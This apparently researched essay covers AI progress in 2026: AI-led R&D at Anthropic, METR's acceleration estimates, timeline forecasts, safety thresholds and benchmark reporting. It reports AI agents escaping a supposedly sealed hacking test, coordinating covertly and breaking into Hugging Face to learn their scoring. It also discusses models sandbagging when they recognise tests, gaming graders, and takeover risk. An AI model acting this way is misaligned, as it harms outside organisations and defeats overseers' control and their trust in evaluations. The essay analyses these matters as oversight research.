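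Naam says he could be wrong and asks for better data. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion but expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon without one. This is a fair point about dates, because progress is already fast and would continue on its current trend even if the loop were too weak to run away.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

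In September, Anthropic published some of the data needed for this debate. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August.

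According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but more than 90% of it was at least a collaboration between people and Claude. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

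Anthropic compiled a list of about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Because Anthropic used its own models to grade its models, the exact figure warrants caution. The rise from February is harder to dismiss, provided the company graded both months the same way.

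The share of work that Claude led also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If those tasks had taken 26% of the working time and now took none, the overall speed-up would be only 35%, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. A larger speed-up would have to come partly from the collaborative work.

Extrapolating the share is even less certain. It rose by about 25 points in six months, so a straight line gives 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. But adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, and fitting one to the same two figures gives 92% in February 2027. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. However, the remaining tasks may well be the hardest, and a curve fitted to the early ones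 can't show that.

METR tried to measure the speed directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

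Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

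Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could be explained by a single jump in capability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain. But Anthropic might optimise more for its own benchmarks than for public ones, a possibility that *Over eight months of progress in two* raised about Mythos Preview. That would inflate the growth in its internal scores.

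Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) mentions those redactions alongside Anthropic's plan to go public later that month at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR says it received free use of Claude but no payment. The finding that progress has sped up seems fairly solid for tasks with clear answers, but the factor of two doesn't seem solid.

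Doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than doubling staff productivity, because researchers also wait for experiments to run, and working faster doesn't give them more chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double, and says the AI Futures Project's model would give a figure of around eight.

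### Three milestones before superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path to superintelligence into stages. It defines these stages mostly by what an AI company would choose to do, which avoids having to score intelligence.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
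| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work |

Superintelligence comes after these. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would come close to Bostrom's 1998 definition but could still fall short of DeepMind's.

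*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A week later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

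In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher before mid-2028.

A forecast date depends on both the distance left and the speed of progress, and Kokotajlo changed his estimates of both in the spring revision. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the old assumptions give 12.3 doublings and about 68 months, while the new ones give 10.7 doublings and 43 months. His actual dates were earlier because he also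 allowed for the doublings to speed up. Lowering the required horizon shortens the forecast by six to nine months, depending on the doubling time, and the faster doubling shortens it by at least 16.

Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would really need, and it may not be any finite number. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accepted this as a huge weakness of the method and turned to other measures, including how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The November update uses several approaches:

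| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's finding | February 2027 (median) |

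The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods are not independent. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest reason for their revision, and much of their other data also comes from inside Anthropic. From the report, they infer that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches METR's central estimates, since 80% of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7. If the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers were right, the same share would give only about 1.3.

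The February date relies on rare, fast runs of a forecasting model that had just failed badly. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and the February date comes from keeping only the runs that match that surprise. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their forecast is good evidence that well-informed people now take 2027 seriously, but the month in which a language model crosses any of these thresholds is still mostly guesswork.

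In one toy model by Tom Davidson, the last step, to superintelligence, takes about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Forethought and Naam disagree about whether they can.

### Forecasts that came too late, and some that came too early

Ajeya Cotra's January forecast shows how quickly a careful estimate can become outdated. The best model then had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours. No model had yet passed 24 hours by 5 March, but she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours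 by the end of the year.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR later found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week, which is far above Cotra's January median and at the edge of her original range. That is still well short of 100 hours, so she may have overcorrected in March.

Other forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress by a wider margin. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews predictions including those of LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI experts and the public. Todd was on the panel and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members.

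| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd points to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.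 Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

Todd attributes much of his error to uncertainty about the trend. In early 2025, nobody could be sure that the acceleration of April 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new pace continued.

*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the pace it described, and later raised that figure to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at a 65% pace, or from the summer of 2027 to late 2028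 at a 75% pace. Although its pace was too fast, the scenario was evidently closer to events than the consensus it challenged.

Older forecasts of general AI missed by decades. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicting in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. That same year, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Because the archive collects failures, it can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail, but its examples are worth weighing against the recent record.

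People have recently underestimated how quickly AI scores would rise on tests with clear answers, while many forecasts of AI that can do everything have given dates that were too early. It would therefore be a mistake to make every forecast earlier because models did well on FrontierMath sooner than predicted. AI research falls between these cases, since a program can score much of the work, but someone still has to judge which experiments are worth running and whether their results make sense. This makes it especially hard to use either record to correct forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

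*'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports two warnings given at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

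Both are expert judgements rather than outputs of a forecasting model. Christiano's reason explains why capable models might become dangerous, but the three-year timeframe depends on his view of how fast AI is improving. His warning is also about a takeover, which might not require a system that meets DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. Someone could accept his warning and still think that superintelligence in that sense is much more than three years away.

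## How do safety assessments treat models that are dangerous but not superintelligent?

AI developers judge how dangerous a model is by whether it could help cause particular kinds of severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or a biological weapon, so a model can be well short of superintelligence and still count as dangerous. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. By late 2026 the strongest models had crossed several of them. For the remaining thresholds, the main reason to call the risk low was that the models couldn't yet help cause the harm, which gets harder to show as models improve.

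### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills in what should have been a sealed environment. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. At the end of September, METR's president stressed to a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

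The break-in took hacking skill, a route to the internet and a great many copies. It didn't take good judgement about charts or research design, which is where current models fall short of an office worker. Reliability also matters much less for doing harm than for doing useful work. An employer has little use for an agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries. But if 700 agents each have an independent 1% chance of breaking into a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is

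$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 99.9\%$$

Even if each of 700 copies of a model had only a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% if the attempts were independent. These numbers are invented, and real copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways, which lowers the combined chance. Hundreds of clumsy attempts might also alert the target. Still, a success rate that looks negligible in a test of one agent can be enough for a large group to succeed.

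How dangerous a model is depends as much on its access as on its ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers already knew that the models had this ability. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but in all four cases a configuration error left the test environment online, which made the intrusions possible. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth, which dated from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

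Anthropic sells a single model under two names for much the same reason. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The two versions pose different risks despite having the same underlying ability. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

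### Where the lines are

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version effective 8 July 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2) and one for automated research. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets a High and a Critical level for each of three kinds of ability.

| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2: replaces the scarce experts needed for new weapons of that kind | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
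| Cyberattack | No threshold | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to about five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

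Most of these definitions specify one kind of work and the people the model would have to match or help. To meet the CB-2 definition, a model has to give a well-funded team the help it would otherwise get from one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. That standard is very high but covers a single narrow field, so a model could meet it and still be very bad at running a small office.

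The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for the same three threats, among others. A model reaches the strictest level for AI research if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical level.

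Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, but the company tests for hacking ability and restricts access to Mythos partly because of that ability. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, a High rating in biology or hacking leads OpenAI to tighten security and, when it releases the model to outsiders, to add safeguards against misuse. The commentary adds that a High rating in hacking probably also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. These internal safeguards are needed because controls on customers have no effect on models that are still inside the company, as the Hugging Face agents were.

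### Hacking tests and the Critical level

A standard test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find text hidden behind deliberate security flaws. GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began to plan as though every new model might reach High cybersecurity risk. This was sensible because, at that pace, a model could reach High between one round of testing and the next.

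The models reached High within months. In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity. It later concluded from test results and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical ability in a newer model, and announced this the next day. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has reached Critical, but it is the right test for a severe harm because waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. The 2025 commentary noted, however, that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating. Without a specified response, a threshold gives a warning but does little to oblige the company to act.

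### Biology: helping experts without replacing them

Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the tests behind that verdict, in which people used the model on difficult scientific problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare earths.

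Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. If participants used all 16 hours, or two working days, Mythos 5.2 made them about 7.5 times as fast. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overstated how new its ideas were.

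The evidence for keeping Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 is largely its poor judgement, which also spoiled related models' work for Epoch AI. MCNAIR reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 and found that most of Anthropic's case similarly depended on the model failing to give good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice in tests that people had to run. Such tests are slow and expensive, and these had only 16 people per scenario. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubts that this method would detect when a model overcomes its weaknesses. He would also like Anthropic to state what score would have crossed the line. That seems reasonable, since a feasibility score of 3 is clearly too low but nobody outside the company knows whether 6 would be high enough.

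### Has AI research doubled its pace?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research should be easier to apply because it has a numerical test. The threshold is crossed if overall AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI research tools caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

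Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because it takes more than doubling the yearly gain. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so the yearly gain would have to be $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold, not 18-fold.

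In July Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not meet the test for dramatic acceleration. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. That week Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz rejects that judgment.

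These people are looking at much the same estimate. METR's central figure of 1.9 is just below the line at 2, but its range of uncertainty extends well to either side, so it can't show which side of the line Anthropic is on. However, the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, and Anthropic had just told investors that one might be imminent. Based on the policy's wording alone, Cotra and Mowshowitz seem to have the better case.

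Anthropic also changed the definition in July. Under the new wording, AI tools can make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace stays constant or slows. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI brings it back to the old rate, then AI accounts for half of all progress but the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady pace is not a sign of that. This is a fair way to define a runaway process, but it is less useful for judging how much a company depends on its models.

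### "It can't do that yet"

In an inability argument, assessors conclude that a model won't cause a harm because it lacks an ability the harm requires. The argument is appealing because it applies whatever the model's aims and however weak its safeguards, so assessors don't have to work out what the model is trying to do. Under Anthropic's policy, an early case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations".

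To test whether a model is unable to do something, evaluators have to try hard to make it succeed. This effort, called elicitation, includes giving the model good tools, letting it reason in writing and taking the best of several attempts. A model that fails a half-hearted test may only have needed better supporting software. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its earlier tests left out basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the effect was probably small.

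A model that repeatedly fails a task may also still be able to do it. If it fails 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 straight failures. Rates that low still matter, because in the example of 700 agents, a 1% chance of success for each agent made a successful attack almost certain.

Evaluators also used to leave a safety margin. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger level, so that somewhat larger models would still be safe. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates because the science was not good enough to predict how large a buffer was needed. Its best task-based tests of automated research have since saturated. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed the AI research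 threshold then in force was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A more basic problem is that failing a test is evidence of inability only if the model was trying, and a model that can tell it is being tested may fail deliberately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists greater awareness of testing among the limitations of its case, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow. To rule out deliberate underperformance, evaluators need evidence about the model's aims, which the inability argument was meant to make unnecessary. The argument therefore works well for a weak model but loses its main advantage as the model becomes capable enough to deceive its testers.

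### METR's review of the August risk report

The August report assesses the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. It starts with an inability argument, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the abilities needed to do harm unnoticed). It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

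*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of that case, agreed in October that the risk had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

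The reason a model's risk was rated low matters more than the rating itself, because it affects whether later models are likely to be safe too. If good monitoring kept the risk low, the next model might be about as safe as the last one, but if limited ability did, each more capable model weakens the case. Anthropic has released several more capable models since July, so agreement that the risk was low then is poor evidence that it was low in December.

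Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change before publication. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of an earlier Anthropic report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its argument that the risk from automated research was very low.

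### A line or a slope?

The advantage of a threshold is that a developer commits to it before it has a finished model and a launch date. Customers, employees and regulators can then ask whether the developer kept the commitment. A continuous description, such as a chart of rising success rates, contains more information but doesn't oblige anyone to act. Mowshowitz describes this kind of gradual increase as a frog that "continues to boil." In Anthropic's biology tests, the estimate of working days saved rose from 8.4 to 15 between two models, and no point in that increase required a response.

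Abilities improve gradually and tests are noisy, so a model near a danger threshold can be judged to fall on either side. This uncertainty also tends to favour release. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make developers more likely to conclude that a threshold hasn't been crossed, because they have to find positive evidence of danger and good tests for it often don't exist. It proposes intermediate warning levels, each with its own response. Google's alert thresholds already work somewhat like this, and Anthropic's policy accepts that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible for automated research.

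Developers can also apply safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. In 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. This approach keeps the clear obligation that a threshold creates and places the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who should bear it when a mistake could be catastrophic. It is harder to sustain when the safeguards are expensive or would delay a release.

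Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing companies' claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could check. Developers also know which verdict would let them release a model, which is a good reason not to rely on their verdicts alone, even if those verdicts are honest.

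Anthropic replies that nobody can yet write the tests in advance. It says in its policy that fixed lists of tests and safeguards proved too rigid, so it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. When it introduced this approach, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about both the benefits and the shortcomings of its earlier policy. It also argues that a company that paused alone could make matters worse, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to METR's report on AI research were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

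The point about tests is convincing, since a test written in 2024 would be almost useless for a model of late 2026. The argument against one developer pausing alone is plausible, but any developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic accepts that it would be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's argument is good enough, and it has opened its own reports to outside reviewers, who have criticised them in public.

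Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. If it doesn't, Anthropic's conclusion that a model falls just short of the threshold means that no outside review is required.

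## How should an intermediate capability be described?

A good description of a capability between usefulness and superintelligence is a short list of results, each with seven details: the task and its range, the people used for comparison, the success rate, the setup (tools, harness and budget), the date and versions, the uncertainty, and what nobody tested. Leaving out any one of these details leads to a specific mistake, and most of these mistakes have examples from 2026.

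### Seven details and the mistakes they prevent

The press release for the International AI Safety Report, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, stated that AI could complete some software tasks that take a programmer "multiple hours", but it left out the success rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts prepared for governments, gives a figure of about half an hour. Both are probably right, because the best systems at that point had a 50% success rate on tasks of just over two hours and an 80% success rate on tasks of 25 minutes. Without the success rates, the report and its press release seem to disagree by a factor of about five.

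The range of a task matters because models can do well on one version and badly on another. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. A test with only the American questions would have overstated the models' accuracy on everyday culture in general.

The claim "humans score 100%" doesn't specify which humans. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that humans can solve every game in the test, meaning that ten members of the public tried each game and at least two finished it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. A model that scores 60% is therefore well below the 100% human figure but above the estimated average for the testers.

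A description of a capability should include the date and version of the test as well as the model. By changing the harness, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, about a threefold gain. The official score of 7.8% came from a private set of games, so comparing it with 38.3% would make the gain look fivefold. Published figures can also change. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score as 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%.

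When scores are reported without their uncertainty, people rank models by noise. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize's testing policy is to score each model on a single run. The private set it uses for public models had 55 games at launch, so failing one game completely lowers a score by 1.8 points, only slightly less than the 2.28 points between GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2.

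The same table uses a dash to show that Fable 5.1 has no score, but a hurried reader could take it for a zero. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) handles missing results better. It reports a score of 30.2% and explains that there was only time to test one reasoning setting, so readers should not take that score as the model's best.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The setup is the detail people most often leave out, and it can change a result substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. We need to know how the scoring works to interpret either number.

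Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has several levels. The player gets no instructions, only a few keys and sometimes the option to click on a cell. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model finishes it in $a$, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%, one that takes ten times as many earns 1%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total and the first only a fifteenth.

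So 62.7% doesn't mean Astra solved 62.7% of the games. A model would get that score if it finished every level but used 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it used only slightly more actions than people but never finished the last of five levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally uses about as many actions as people do. Most of Astra's missing points therefore probably came from levels it never finished.

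The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same bare interface. The model sees the game and any notes it wrote in its earlier replies, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each move. If the model works out that one block opens a door but doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again on the next turn.

The 99.9% comes from the "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when the conversation gets too long. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters.

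ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when each has to choose what to write down. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The 99.9% is more relevant to a company considering Astra, because any customer can turn those features on. Comparing Astra with another model requires scores from the same harness.

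OpenAI didn't provide that in its launch table, which lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI notes in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. TNW admits that it repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% figures without that caveat, and now gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. That makes the improvement eightfold instead of thirteenfold, which is still very large, so OpenAI had little to gain from the mismatch.

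"With memory" may not be enough to describe the better setup. Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. That run should have had little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably came from summarising the history. Within the standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

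It also matters whether someone built the harness specifically for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another when it used a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. Such a score mostly measures the designers' knowledge of the games, which is why ARC Prize at first refused to use special harnesses for official scores. ARC Prize was still defending a single standard setup after OpenAI published its July results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's adapter differs because it uses general features from the company's products. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

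Astra can be described as more efficient than people in the number of actions it took, but not in cost. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the private set still had 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they finished, so Astra was about 20 times as expensive.

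ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve them in the standard harness. ARC Prize's conclusion seems right given both scores. Astra can learn an unfamiliar closed game at least as efficiently as people do, provided that its software handles memory.

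### Which AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

Leaving out the setup can also give credit to the wrong system. Less than a week after launching Astra, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with a fluid that starts at rest reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to divide the credit properly. Without that detail, readers could easily assume that Astra, the famous new model, had produced the proof.

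| Contributor | What it did |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, a public model | Turned the finished proof into Lean and verified it, in 17 hours |
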